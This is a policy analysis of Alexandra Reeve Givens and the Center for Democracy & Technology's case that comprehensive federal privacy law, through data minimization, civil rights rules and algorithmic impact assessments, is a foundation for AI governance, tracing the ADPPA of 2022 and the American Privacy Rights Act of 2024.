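# Alexandra Reeve Givens on Federal Privacy Law as a Foundation for AI Governance

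## Why Givens and CDT begin AI regulation with privacy law

A comprehensive privacy law is a single statute that covers personal data across most of the economy. The European Union has one, while the United States has separate federal laws for health records, school records and young children's data. Congress has debated a comprehensive law for more than two decades. In *A New Agenda for Tech Regulation Beyond AI* (November 2026), the technology researcher Alice Marwick still listed one as a priority.

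Supporters of a federal privacy law used to talk mainly about advertisers and data brokers. They now argue that it would also regulate AI, because AI systems learn from personal data and companies then use those systems to judge people. Alexandra Reeve Givens has made this argument to both chambers of Congress as president and CEO of the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a nonprofit that works on civil rights and civil liberties in technology. Aspen Ideas' *Alexandra Reeve Givens* lists her as chief or senior counsel to the Senate Judiciary Committee from 2011 to 2016. She came to CDT from Georgetown Law, where she was founding director of a technology policy institute, according to the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Alexandra Reeve Givens* (2023).

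### The law Givens wants to replace

In *Testimony of Alexandra Reeve Givens*, Givens (2023) told a House subcommittee on March 1, 2023, that Americans' main general privacy protection comes from Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which lets the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) act against unfair or deceptive business practices. Congress wrote Section 5 long before the internet, and it is poorly suited to protecting privacy. Jessica Rich, a former head of consumer protection at the FTC, explained why at the same hearing (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). To prove a practice unfair, the agency must show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, and privacy injuries are often subjective. The agency also cannot impose civil penalties for a first violation.

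Deception is easier to prove, since a company that breaks its own privacy policy has misled its customers. Enforcement therefore came to depend on what companies disclosed. Under this approach, known as notice and consent, a company writes a policy, the user accepts it, and the company may then do most of what the policy discloses.

Givens objected to relying on privacy policies and user consent for two reasons. First, nobody has time to read all the policies they encounter. She cited a 2008 study by Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor, who estimated that doing so would take a person 244 hours a year, or 40 minutes a day. The estimate is old, but her point would hold even if it were far off. Second, reading the policies would not help much, because people can only accept the terms or go without the service, and few can go without an internet provider or the one network their family uses. She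 didn't think European-style consent pop-ups would solve the problem, since companies design them to steer people toward "accept."

Sector-specific laws leave gaps too. HIPAA, the health privacy law, covers doctors and insurers but not a commercial journaling app, even if the user writes about depression in it. Data brokers, which compile and sell profiles of people, operate in these gaps. Givens pointed to a Duke University report that found one of them selling a list called "Consumers with Clinical Depression in the United States."

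Givens asked Congress for rules that apply whether or not a person clicks to consent. The central rule, data minimization, would let a company collect and use only the data it needs for the service a person requested or for another purpose listed in the law. She also wanted a civil rights provision that would forbid companies to use personal data in ways that discriminate by race, sex, religion, disability or another protected trait. A company can discriminate without recording the trait itself if it uses a proxy, which is other data correlated with the trait. Her examples were zip codes for race and Facebook likes for religion.

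A private right of action lets individuals sue a company for breaking the law. Givens called it essential because the FTC and the state attorneys general will never have the staff to watch the whole data economy. Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. It has become harder to negotiate as states have passed their own privacy laws; the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, counted 18 states with comprehensive ones by June 2024. Givens wanted narrower preemption and a broader right to sue than the American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA), a 2022 House bill, provided, but she still urged the committee to take the bill up again.

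### How a privacy law would reach AI

That testimony discussed AI only in a short closing section. The fullest account of the link between privacy law and AI regulation came eight months later from Givens's colleague Samir Jain, CDT's vice president of policy. *Statement of Samir Jain* (Jain, 2023) was written for one of the Senate's AI Insight Forums, a series of meetings at which senators heard from outside experts.

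The argument starts with incentives. Advertising already gave companies a financial reason to hoard personal data, and the need for training data gives them another reason to collect it or reuse what they hold. They can take it from the open web, buy it from brokers or specialist suppliers, or use their own customers' data. Clearview AI gathered billions of images of faces online and built a system that can identify almost anyone. Large stores of training data also attract hackers, and foreign governments can buy Americans' data from brokers to train models of their own.

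The next problem is leakage. A model can "memorize" parts of its training data and reproduce them in its output, so a detail someone gave to one company reaches a stranger. In a subtler version, called a membership inference attack, the attacker learns only that a certain person's record was in the training set. Jain gave the example of a model that recommends HIV treatments, where knowing that someone's record was used in training is enough to reveal the diagnosis. Chatbots add to the data that could leak, because people type in symptoms and money troubles that they would never put into a search box.

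Employers, lenders and landlords make decisions using software that scores people from their data. Givens warned that this software can weigh factors irrelevant to the decision or make inferences that come close to a protected trait. Because people who are rejected usually cannot see when this happens, she and Jain both wanted algorithmic impact assessments, which are documented reviews of what a system does, how its makers designed it, what harm it may cause and how they have reduced that harm.

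The table matches these harms to the provisions that CDT proposed.

| Harm | Provision | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| Companies stockpile personal data for training | Data minimization; a national registry of data brokers with one place to request deletion | Less personal data circulates and ends up in training sets |
| A model reveals details about people | Data minimization; tighter limits on sensitive data; security duties | The most damaging details stay out of the model |
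| Advertisers use AI to exploit vulnerable people | A right to opt out of targeted ads; a ban on targeting known minors | Advertisers lose the use of the profile |
| Software discriminates through proxies | Civil rights provision | The use is unlawful even if the company collected the data lawfully |
| Outsiders cannot see how a system decides | Algorithmic impact assessment | The company must test the system and document the results |

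Privacy law addresses some of these problems better than others. Data minimization addresses stockpiling well. It does less about memorization, because much of what language models learn from is already on public web pages, and a privacy law covers those pages only if it counts public information as personal data. The last two rows describe anti-discrimination and product-testing rules inside a privacy bill, and a legislator could remove both and still have a privacy law.

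### The Xerox case

An example from the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Consumer Privacy Should Be Featured at the Hearing* (2023) shows how much depends on those two rows. Jain and Eric Null, co-director of CDT's privacy project, sent the letter to House members on October 17, and Jain used the example again in November. Xerox studied which of its employees were likely to stay and found that those who lived far from the office were more likely to quit. An employer could easily use this finding to screen applicants, because replacing staff is expensive and the address on an application is enough to work out the distance. But the workers with long commutes came from lower-income neighborhoods, so screening by distance would have systematically excluded people from those neighborhoods. Xerox noticed this and adopted a policy of not screening applicants on commuting time.

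If Xerox had been less careful, data minimization alone might not have prevented the harm. A strict reading of the rule might have, because the applicant gave her address so that the company could contact her, and feeding it into a model of staff turnover is a different purpose. But the employer could reasonably reply that it collects applications to decide whom to hire, that it cares how long people stay, and that the address helps predict this. On this reading, the data is necessary for the purpose and the employer has followed the rule. Commuting distance really does predict turnover, which makes it dangerous as a proxy but is also the employer's best argument that it needs the data.

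A civil rights provision avoids this problem because it applies to how the use of data affects protected groups, however the employer describes its purpose. The Xerox case fits such a provision imperfectly, since income is missing from the usual lists of protected traits. The screen would violate the provision only if neighborhood income correlated with a listed trait such as race, as it does in many American cities. The provision would also have to cover discriminatory effects as well as intent, because nothing in CDT's account suggests that anyone at Xerox meant to exclude anybody. Someone also had to look for the link between distance and income, which is the purpose of an impact assessment. The case therefore called for a civil rights provision supported by an impact assessment, and minimization would have helped only partly at best.

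The hiring cases that Givens took to the Senate a week after her House appearance are even harder for data minimization to address. In her March 8 *Testimony of Alexandra Reeve Givens*, Givens (2023) described a screening tool that Amazon abandoned after finding that it marked down résumés mentioning women's colleges or women's sports teams. Another tool favored candidates named Jared who had "lacrosse" on their résumés. Hiring requires résumés, so a rule against collecting too much data would not have affected either tool. In a third case, a researcher answered an English-language video interview in German, and the software still rated her a 73% match for the job. That result raises the question of whether the product measured anything at all, which is more basic than questions of privacy or bias.

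Givens noted that an AI system with a disparate impact on a protected group, meaning a disproportionate effect on its members, can violate existing civil rights law. Jain explained that CDT wanted more than existing law because the firms that build and deploy the software don't always look like the entities civil rights laws traditionally cover, and because a person turned down for a job or a loan may never learn that an AI system was involved.

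### How strong the claim is

Null and Jain, officials at the Center for Democracy & Technology, use the boldest wording. In their October letter, they called comprehensive privacy legislation "a foundational pillar of AI governance" and described passing it as the first step against AI-related harms. The setting partly explains this emphasis, since they were writing about a House hearing titled "Building the Foundation for the Use of Artificial Intelligence" and asking leaders of the committee that had approved the ADPPA the year before to revive the bill.

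A week later, Givens (2023) made a smaller claim in *Statement of Alexandra Reeve Givens*, which offered the Senate's forum on innovation a list of five steps. The first was mandatory audits and impact assessments, and she warned against letting companies certify themselves against vague standards. The second was baseline protections for civil rights, privacy and data security, and under it she described a comprehensive privacy law as an "immediate step" to address "certain AI harms." The third was separate legislation for particular high-risk uses, which covered fraud by deepfake and the biosecurity and national security risks of frontier models, the most capable AI systems. The last two steps dealt with the government's own use of AI and with research and standards.

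Givens did not say that the list was in order of importance, so second place is weak evidence of priority. The word "certain" does limit her claim, however. Restrictions on personal data would do almost nothing about a model that helps someone design a pathogen, and Givens did not claim otherwise.

As a fallback, she said that if no privacy law passed, any AI package "must" still contain the core provisions: a ban on discrimination by AI systems, testing and transparency to expose it, baseline privacy protections and data security. Jain took the same position in November. This weakens the idea of a foundation in one respect. If the provisions work equally well inside an AI bill, CDT's case is for the provisions, and a privacy statute is a convenient way to enact them. That convenience matters a lot in Congress, where a negotiated text with votes from both parties is rare. But it is a political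 argument about which bill to pass first, and it would be much weaker if an AI bill with the same provisions were more likely to pass.

Her other statements fit the modest version. When Representative Kat Cammack asked about ChatGPT at the March 1 hearing, Givens began her answer, according to Hendrix, with impact assessments, to find out which companies are using these tools and make sure they design and deploy them responsibly. On March 8 Givens cited the ADPPA only for its impact assessment provision, and described that approach as "not a solve-all." Part of that testimony concerned harms that a law on commercial data would not obviously reach. For example, the Michigan unemployment agency's software wrongly labeled between 20,000 and 40,000 people's applications as fraudulent. In January 2026 she told another House committee that AI innovation needs safeguards for civil rights, privacy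 and human dignity, with working federal agencies to enforce the law, according to the Center for Democracy & Technology's *January U.S. Newsletter*.

Other groups also wanted privacy law early. Amba Kak (2023), of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, urged the same House subcommittee that October to prioritize enforceable data minimization as a way to govern AI with existing tools. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, asked the leaders of the Senate Commerce Committee to pass national privacy legislation before any law specific to AI. The Chamber and CDT agreed that privacy law should come first but disagreed about what it should contain. The Chamber's first recommendation was a single national standard, which means broad preemption, while CDT wanted preemption kept narrow.

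### The objection from AI training

The main case against CDT's position is that limits on data would do more harm than good. Huddleston (2024), a Cato Institute fellow, made this case to the House AI Task Force in June 2024 in *Statement of Jennifer Huddleston*. She argued that industries from agriculture to medicine use data in ways that benefit people, and that many privacy proposals would burden those uses, free speech and AI innovation as well as abuses of data. She wanted Congress to regulate narrowly, against clearly defined harms. Huddleston and Hopp (2025) drew on the same body of research in *Comments of Jennifer Huddleston and Emma Hopp*, written in April 2025 when the House Energy and Commerce Committee asked for advice on a new privacy framework.

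Data minimization could do this. Suppose an appointment-booking app has ten years of records, and an engineer realizes they could be used to train a good model for spotting patients at risk of missing treatment. No one who booked an appointment asked for that model, so under a strict rule the company could use the records for it only if a permitted purpose in the statute covers the project. People often think of useful applications for data only after they have collected it, and a rule tied to the original request will block some of them.

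Jain conceded that AI models need data and that the data must be representative, but he used this to argue against a different rule, requiring consent. If a developer trains only on people who opted in, and one group opts in less often than others, the training data is skewed and the model may serve that group worse. Requiring consent would also repeat the present system's problems of unread policies and forced choices. He therefore wanted to make developers responsible for protecting privacy. He said they should leave out sources known to be full of identifiable information, exclude especially sensitive data such as biometrics, and strip names and Social Security numbers from the rest. They could add statistical noise during training so that no individual's record leaves a clear trace (differential privacy), or train on synthetic data that imitates the patterns in real records. After training,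 they should attack their own models to see what information leaks. He admitted that the tools for removing personal details are imperfect and tend to work better in majority languages.

This is a good answer to anyone who would regulate AI training by consent, but a less complete one to Cato, which objects to limits on use, because Jain was asking for such limits. Jain also wanted companies to exclude sensitive data and to show that their models are not biased against protected groups. He didn't resolve the tension between these demands, since it is hard to test a model for racial bias without knowing anyone's race.

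How much AI training a minimization rule would block depends on small differences in wording. Jain would let companies process the data they need for "the service or product they are offering." A firm that offers a chatbot can argue that it needs training data for that product, so this wording leaves room for most of the AI industry's current practice. In her spoken answers on March 1, which Hendrix transcribed, Givens tied the limit to the service "that the user expects." A stranger whose photograph a company scraped from the web is not a user and has no such expectation, so this wording would stop a good deal of current practice unless Congress added model training to the list of permitted purposes.

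## The American Data Privacy and Protection Act of 2022

The ADPPA was the first comprehensive privacy bill that a congressional committee sent toward a floor vote, according to Brookings' *Federal privacy negotiators should accept victory gracefully* (2022). Earlier bills had stalled over preemption and the private right of action. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, H.R. 8152* (2022) compares several of them. A House Republican draft of November 2021 would have overridden state law and allowed no private lawsuits. A bill from Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, would have allowed lawsuits and left stronger state laws in place. The ADPPA drew on both approaches. It would have overridden most state privacy laws and let individuals sue, with exceptions on both counts. Frank Pallone and Cathy McMorris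 Rodgers, the senior Democrat and Republican on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, introduced it on June 21, 2022.

### Data minimization and AI training

The bill's minimization rule was closer to Givens's later wording, which was about what a user expects, than to Jain's, which was about what a company offers. The U.S. House of Representatives' *American Data Privacy and Protection Act* (2022) would have allowed a company to collect, process or transfer personal data only when "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to provide a specific product or service the person requested, or to serve one of 17 permitted purposes. Those purposes included billing, security, fraud prevention, public-interest research and some advertising.

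The permitted purpose that matters most for AI would have let a company use data it had collected for a product to develop or improve that product. A chatbot company could therefore have trained on its users' conversations to improve the chatbot. The appointment-booking app could have used its ten years of records to improve booking, but a new tool for spotting patients at risk is a different product, so the company would have needed another permitted purpose, such as research. Because its records reveal people's medical care, which the bill classed as sensitive, the company would also have had to show that the use was "strictly necessary."

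The bill's definition of "covered data," the personal data it regulated, left out publicly available information, including anything on a website that all members of the public could visit or join. Most of what language models learn from would therefore have stayed outside the law. A photograph did not count as biometric information, but a face template made from one did. The bill never treated biometric information as public, so the templates that Clearview AI builds would have been covered data. However, the bill exempted companies while they processed data on behalf of a government agency, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, warned that this gave companies like Clearview too much leeway.

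The ADPPA would thus have limited what companies did with their own customers' data and done much less about scraping.

### The civil rights clause and the assessments

Section 207 dealt with AI most directly. It barred companies from using covered data in a way that discriminated by race, color, sex, disability, religion or national origin, or that "otherwise makes unavailable" equal access to goods or services on any of those grounds. It exempted private clubs, as well as companies that used data to diversify a pool of applicants, participants or customers, or to test themselves for unlawful discrimination.

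The self-testing exception eased but didn't solve the problem Jain left open, of how to test for racial bias without data on race. The exception applied only to the civil rights clause. The bill also treated race as sensitive data, so a company would still have needed a permitted purpose to collect it for testing. Compliance with a legal obligation was probably the best fit.

The clause did not mention discriminatory effects. Two days before the committee's vote, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2022) told it that courts had generally read "otherwise makes unavailable" to cover disparate impact. But the Supreme Court had divided on such questions, and the ACLU wanted the bill to name disparate impact explicitly. The committee did not add the term to the clause.

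The bill also required two kinds of review for software that uses machine learning or similarly complex techniques to make, or help people make, decisions about covered data.

| | Impact assessment | Design evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Who | A large data holder whose algorithm poses a "consequential risk of harm" | A company of any size that knowingly develops an algorithm for a "consequential decision" |
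| When | Within two years of enactment, then every year | Before the company deploys the algorithm |
| What | Design, purpose, training data, inputs and outputs; whether the algorithm is necessary and proportionate; steps to reduce harm | Design, structure and inputs, including training data, with the aim of reducing the same harms |
| Who sees it | The FTC within 30 days; Congress on request; the public only if the company publishes a summary | The same |

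The bill defined a large data holder as one that had annual revenue of at least $250 million and handled data on more than five million people or devices, including sensitive data on more than 200,000. The bill required its assessment to describe how it was reducing potential harms, including harms to minors, unequal access to housing, jobs, health care, insurance and credit, and disparate impact by race, sex, party registration and other traits.

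These reviews had weaknesses. The bill's definitions did not include "consequential decision" or "consequential risk of harm," so companies would have had to rely on FTC guidance to know which systems qualified. Companies would have had to describe their efforts to reduce harm, but the bill set no limit on how biased a system could be. The version that the ACLU read also required companies to use an independent auditor where possible, but the text the committee reported did not. Givens later warned the Senate against letting companies certify themselves, which the reported bill came fairly close to doing.

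### A tenant-screening score

Suppose a company sells landlords a score that predicts whether an applicant will pay the rent. The company calculates the score from the applicant's income, credit history, past addresses, and eviction filings in court records. People from certain neighborhoods get lower scores.

The court filings alone would be public information, but they become covered data once the company merges them with her income. Under the minimization rule, the company may then use only the data necessary for the apartment she requested. A landlord could easily defend checking her income and payment history, even though income is sensitive and the stricter test applies. Checking her browsing history would be much harder to defend. Her past addresses fall in between, and the company could argue, like the employer in the Xerox case, that they help predict what the landlord needs to know.

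If Black applicants received most of the low scores, the civil rights clause would give her a better argument. She would not have to prove that anyone meant to discriminate if the court accepted the ACLU's reading. Renters can already bring disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 2015. The ADPPA would have added an explicit duty for both the company that makes the score and the landlord who uses it.

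The company's size would determine whether anyone had assessed the score. A company with $300 million in revenue and files on enough renters would have to submit an assessment to the FTC every year, while one with $100 million would have to complete only the design evaluation. The applicant would have no right to see the result in either case.

She could sue over the discrimination, but the bill didn't let individuals sue a company for breaking the minimization rule or skipping an assessment. Before suing, she would have to notify the FTC and her state's attorney general, who would have 60 days to decide whether to step in. If the application form committed her to arbitration, she might never reach a court, because the bill voided such agreements only for minors and for claims involving gender or partner-based violence or physical harm. AT&T had used an arbitration clause to defeat EFF's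 lawsuit over customers' location data.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act already governs companies that compile reports on tenants. Under the ADPPA, a company that met that law's privacy requirements would have been treated as meeting the bill's "related requirements" for the same data. A screening company could probably have used this provision to avoid the minimization rule. The applicant could have answered that the civil rights clause still applied, since the older law contains no comparable ban on discrimination. The bill required the FTC to issue guidance on the question within a year.

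### Job applicants

The bill's definition of "covered data" excluded employee data, as well as information that a prospective employer collected during hiring and used solely for purposes related to the person's status as an applicant. Since the civil rights clause and the assessments both depended on covered data, an employer that ran résumés through a biased model would generally not have violated either requirement.

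This gap is serious for Givens because hiring was her main example of AI harm in her March 8, 2023 testimony. Amazon's résumé tool and the software that favored candidates named Jared both processed application materials. In the Xerox example, the employer would also take the applicant's address from her application. CDT used that example in October 2023 while urging the House to revive the ADPPA, but the bill as reported would probably not have stopped the practice.

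The bill's text was somewhat inconsistent, because it required impact assessments to address employment harms, among others. That requirement could still have mattered for job advertisements targeted with consumer data, and it might have covered a software vendor that used applicants' information for purposes beyond a single employer's hiring. The ACLU thought it unclear whether hiring-software vendors would have to assess their products at all, and asked the committee to fix the exclusion.

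The committee instead widened the exclusion to cover information about employees acting in a professional capacity. In *House Panel Passes Data Privacy Bill* (2022), the HR Policy Association, which represents employers, describes such exclusions as one of its longstanding goals. The bill would have preserved state laws protecting employees' privacy, along with federal and state employment discrimination law. These laws offer real protections, but they were already in place, and CDT argued that existing law left gaps.

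In her March 1, 2023 testimony, Givens named employment, lending and tenant screening as areas where AI affects people's lives, then called the ADPPA "a meaningful step in the right direction" without mentioning the exclusion. Her description was reasonable for lending and tenant screening, with the complications above, although the ACLU pointed out that the bill also left out most banks because the FTC does not regulate them.

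### From the draft to the committee vote

CDT's support was conditional from the start. In a letter of June 13, 2022, the Center for Democracy & Technology (2022) called the discussion draft "a good start" and the best public, bipartisan vehicle for privacy protections, but asked for clearer and stronger language on data minimization, limits on use and civil rights. It also warned that few individual lawsuits would meet the draft's "onerous requirements." CDT mentioned "data-driven discrimination" but not AI in the letter, which suggests that it valued these provisions before it presented them as AI policy.

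The committee published a revised text on July 19 and approved it 53–2 the next day. Byte Back (2022), a privacy law blog, listed the main changes. Individuals could begin suing two years after the law took effect instead of four, but they could no longer sue businesses that had less than $25 million in revenue, handled few people's data and earned less than half their revenue from transferring it. The revision added race, religion, union membership and browsing history across websites to the definition of sensitive data. It also gave California's privacy agency the power to enforce the federal law.

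The revision also expanded the permitted purposes. WilmerHale's *Federal Privacy Proposal Advances Through House Committee* (2022) highlighted first-party advertising, in which a company uses its own data to market its own products. The law firm also noted that it exempted more state laws from preemption, including laws on encryption and public health.

Judged against CDT's June letter, the new version was mixed. It would let people sue sooner but kept most of the same obstacles to suing, and its civil rights clause still left disparate impact to the courts. On the day of the vote, *American Data Privacy and Protection Act Clears Committee* (Hendrix, 2022) reported a statement in which Givens nonetheless welcomed the new version as "another step in the right direction." She praised it for protecting civil rights and for placing the burden of privacy mainly on companies.

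### The dispute over preemption

Anna Eshoo and Nanette Díaz Barragán, both California Democrats, cast the two votes against the bill. The committee had rejected Eshoo's amendment to let states pass stricter laws. Other members voted yes but said they would not support the bill on the floor without further changes.

The bill would have barred states from keeping or adopting laws "covered by the provisions of this Act." That would have displaced the comprehensive privacy laws of Colorado, Connecticut, Utah and Virginia and nearly all of California's. The bill exempted a long list of state laws, including civil rights laws, general consumer protection laws, and laws on facial recognition and employee privacy.

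California officials objected that Congress was taking away protections their residents already had. Maureen Mahoney of the California Privacy Protection Agency made this argument in a July 1 memo to lawmakers. Later that month, California's attorney general and nine other state attorneys general asked for a federal "floor, not a ceiling," so that states could respond as technology and business practices changed. EFF agreed and worried that the bill would override state rules on genetic data, data brokers, and biometrics other than face recognition. It argued that states had driven most of the progress on privacy while Congress did nothing.

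This objection is especially strong for AI because the ADPPA's section on algorithms would probably have overridden state rules on the same subject. A state that wanted mid-sized tenant-screening companies to publish yearly assessments would have had to defend the requirement as a civil rights law or under another exception. Adding AI provisions to a privacy bill therefore expands the range of state laws its preemption clause can override.

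Businesses thought the preemption clause was too weak. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2022), which represents technology companies, welcomed a uniform standard but worried that states could still pass their own privacy laws, which different state and federal authorities would enforce inconsistently. In June the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, had complained in *American Data Privacy and Protection Act Review, Part 1* that the draft preempted state law except for a long list of exclusions. Each exclusion would have given companies operating nationally another set of rules to follow, so the standard would have been only partly uniform.

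Although the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, had long wanted a federal floor, it gave the fullest defense of the compromise. In *Evaluating the American Data Privacy and Protection Act*, Fitzgerald and Butler (2022) pointed out that no comprehensive bill with a floor had even reached a committee vote in more than two decades. They judged the ADPPA stronger than California's law in several areas, including minimization and civil rights, and noted that it would protect more than 330 million people instead of 39 million. They added that blocking the ADPPA would not make California's law safe, because a later Congress could override that law with a weaker federal one.

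That argument is strong for the laws of 2022 but weaker as an answer to the attorneys general's concern about future state laws. Fitzgerald and Butler believed the ADPPA could withstand changes in technology, but if its algorithm rules had proved inadequate, only Congress could have replaced them in full.

### Why the House never voted

In 2022, House Speaker Nancy Pelosi of California, who controlled which bills reached the floor, objected to the bill's preemption clause and wanted a new compromise on it. The Nexus, a newsletter, noted that she and other California Democrats had held this position since 2019, and that her statement left room for more talks. In an August 25 letter to Pelosi, described by the Congressional Research Service, 48 public interest groups asked for the bill to move forward, calling it a "meaningful compromise" and warning that failure could delay progress for years.

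Even if the House had passed the bill, Cantwell's committee would have had to handle it in the Senate, and she said it had "major enforcement holes." She and Senator Brian Schatz also wanted a broader duty of loyalty, which would have restricted companies from using people's data against their interests. CDT saw some of the same enforcement defects as Cantwell but was willing to accept them.

Pelosi's objection best explains why the House never voted on the bill, and Cantwell's opposition gave House leaders less reason to bring it to the floor. The committee formally reported the bill on December 30, and it died when that Congress ended days later.

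In March 2023, Givens asked the committee to try again. She said the ADPPA was "not a perfect bill" but "a reasonable middle ground for protecting privacy and civil rights online." Besides narrower preemption and a broader right to sue, she wanted higher penalties for data brokers that failed to register. The bill fined an unregistered broker only $100 a day, up to $10,000 a year, plus the unpaid $100 registration fee. She accepted the rest because she thought a bipartisan bill required compromise. The record supports her, since bills that gave one side everything on lawsuits and preemption had made no progress.

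Givens was more positive about the algorithm provisions, telling the committee that they would help people, regulators and legislators understand AI systems, and that "more public and detailed information" would lead to better policy. Regulators would have received that information and Congress could have asked for it, but the public would have seen only the summaries that companies chose to release. The provisions could still have helped somewhat in preparing later AI rules, because the bill required the FTC to study the assessments and recommend legislation to Congress within three years.

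## The American Privacy Rights Act of 2024 and the removal of its civil rights provisions

Maria Cantwell's opposition had made House leaders less willing to bring the ADPPA to a vote. In April 2024 she and Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who by then chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, released a draft of the American Privacy Rights Act (APRA), so the new bill began with the support in both chambers that the ADPPA had lacked. The House committee published two revised drafts, then introduced the bill on June 25. By that point the bill no longer contained its civil rights provisions, and Givens was urging members to oppose it.

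### The April draft

The first version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *American Privacy Rights Act of 2024* (2024) would have let a company collect, use, keep or transfer personal data only as far as was "necessary, proportionate, and limited" to providing a product or service the person had requested, sending a message the person would reasonably anticipate, or serving one of 15 permitted purposes.

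One of those purposes mattered a good deal for AI training. It would have let a company reuse its customers' data to develop products, including new ones, if it processed the data so that no one could reasonably link it to a person or device. The appointment-booking app could have built its tool for spotting patients at risk if it de-identified its records, whereas the ADPPA's product-development purpose would not have allowed the tool. The bill again excluded public information.

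The civil rights clause kept the ADPPA's wording and its six protected traits, so courts would still have had to decide whether it covered disparate impact. The draft required the FTC to pass evidence of violations to any federal agency with the power to act on them. It also kept the ADPPA's requirements for yearly impact assessments by large data holders and design evaluations by developers. The Record's *With protections against AI bias removed* later reported that independent third parties had to carry out the assessments, but the April text allowed companies to do their own.

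Unlike the ADPPA, the draft would also have required anyone using an algorithm to make or help make a "consequential decision" to notify the people affected and let them opt out. It defined these as decisions about access to housing, employment, education, health care, insurance, credit or places open to the public. The notice would have had to explain how the algorithm worked and what outcomes were possible.

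This would have helped the rejected renter in the tenant-screening example, because she would have known about the score before the landlord used it. The draft also barred companies from denying service to people who exercised their rights, so the landlord could not have turned her away for opting out. But the draft did not require a human to review her application instead, or specify any other alternative.

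Enforcement was stronger than in the ADPPA. The FTC would have gained a new bureau and the power to seek civil penalties for a first violation, a power Jessica Rich had told Congress the agency lacked. State attorneys general could also have sued. Individuals could have sued over discrimination or a denied opt-out as soon as the law took effect, instead of waiting two years, but would usually have had to give the company 30 days' notice. Arbitration clauses would not have blocked claims of "substantial privacy harm," which included harm involving discrimination. The Congressional Research Service (2024) noted both the opt-out right and the immediate right to sue. But as under the ADPPA, individuals could not have sued over a missing assessment or a breach of the basic minimization rule.

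The draft still left a gap for job applicants because it excluded application data, much as the ADPPA had. Its definition of a consequential decision included employment but was limited to decisions that used covered data, so the opt-out would have helped more with targeted job advertisements than with résumé screening.

### What Jain asked for

Jain (2024) gave CDT's view of the draft to a House subcommittee on April 17 in *Testimony of Samir C. Jain*. He said that baseline privacy protections would be a "necessary foundation" for addressing AI. He based this partly on the argument about data collection and leakage he had made to the Senate the year before. He added that people would be more willing to use AI if they trusted it with their data, and that the United States could hardly offer other countries a model for regulating technology while it lacked a basic privacy law.

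Jain also said the impact assessments would give regulators and Congress the information about algorithms they need to improve AI policy. This is CDT's most concrete account of why a privacy law should come before AI rules, and it depends more on the assessments than on data minimization.

Jain called APRA's framework "strong" and asked for refinements:

- **Government contractors.** The draft exempted companies handling data for government agencies. Jain wanted them to follow the agency's instructions, limit their use of the data and keep it secure.
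- **Data brokers.** People could tell all registered brokers at once to stop collecting their data, but had to ask each broker separately to delete what it held. Jain wanted a single deletion request, as in California's Delete Act. He also objected that the "do not collect" request exempted credit reporting agencies.
- **Advertising.** The draft treated advertisements differently depending on whether a company chose them by context, by its own data or by someone else's, without clearly defining these categories.
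- **Minors.** The draft gave extra protection to data about anyone under 17, whether or not the company knew the person's age. Jain warned that this could push companies to verify every user's age, which would mean collecting more data about everyone.

He did not ask for changes to the civil rights clause. He said it would protect "a Black person looking for a job," but did not mention the exclusion of application data, which would have left much of that person's job search unprotected.

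### What changed in June

McMorris Rodgers introduced the *American Privacy Rights Act of 2024* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2024), H.R. 8818, with Frank Pallone and two other committee members. The bill met most of Jain's requests but removed the provisions that dealt with AI most directly.

| Subject | April draft | H.R. 8818 |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory uses of data | Banned for six protected traits | No ban |
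| Review of algorithms | Impact assessments, design evaluations and an FTC study for Congress | None |
| Consequential decisions by algorithm | Notice and a right to opt out | Neither |
| Data that stays on a user's device | Covered, though companies could refuse some requests if the device had its own controls | Not covered, if the company meets certain conditions |
| Data brokers | One request to stop collection | One request to stop collection and another to delete data |
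| Advertising | Key terms undefined | First-party and contextual advertising defined |
| Age of users | No knowledge standard | Extra duties apply if the company knows, or should know from the circumstances, that the user is a minor |
| Government contractors | Exempt | Must assist the agency and follow its instructions |

The definition of substantial privacy harm still included the words "discrimination on the basis of race." It affected how people could sue over other violations, but it did not make discrimination a violation. A new section on "privacy by design" required companies to reduce privacy risks, with particular attention to minors, older people and people with disabilities, but not to check whether an algorithm treated racial groups differently.

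For the renter, the changes would have removed the notice, the opt-out and the new discrimination claim. The Fair Housing Act would still have covered her. The minimization rule would still have limited the data used for her score, but only regulators could have enforced it.

The exclusion for on-device data also mattered for AI. Eric Null of CDT told The Record that it would allow "all kinds of privacy-intrusive practices" because the rules on data minimization, opt-outs and transparency would not apply. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law warned that the gap would grow as devices became powerful enough to do more of their own processing. For example, an app could run a model on a phone to read the owner's messages, infer that she is depressed and choose advertisements to match. If the messages and the inference never left the phone, most of the bill would not have applied.

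The exclusion in the bill as introduced was narrower than The Record's description, which had it covering data that a company pulls from a device. Data lost the exclusion once a company transferred it, and the company had to secure the data and let the owner see, correct, delete and export it. There is a reasonable case for treating data that stays on the device more lightly, since brokers cannot sell it and hackers cannot steal it from a company's servers. That case does not extend to advertising or discrimination, because a company can use a model on the device to exploit or exclude someone without transferring her data.

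### CDT's response

In a statement that appeared in Biometric Update's *Opposition to U.S. federal privacy law grows louder*, Givens called discrimination one of the most serious abuses of personal data and one of the gravest harms to privacy. She said privacy legislation had to clearly prevent it, that APRA no longer did, and that "Members should oppose this version of the bill."

The statement as reported did not mention AI. Givens treated discrimination as a privacy harm in itself, which gave her a reason to keep the clause in a privacy bill even if Congress planned to write AI rules later. Null added that the bill's other limits on data would be less effective without the civil rights protections. He said the deletion would make it "nearly impossible for civil society to support the bill."

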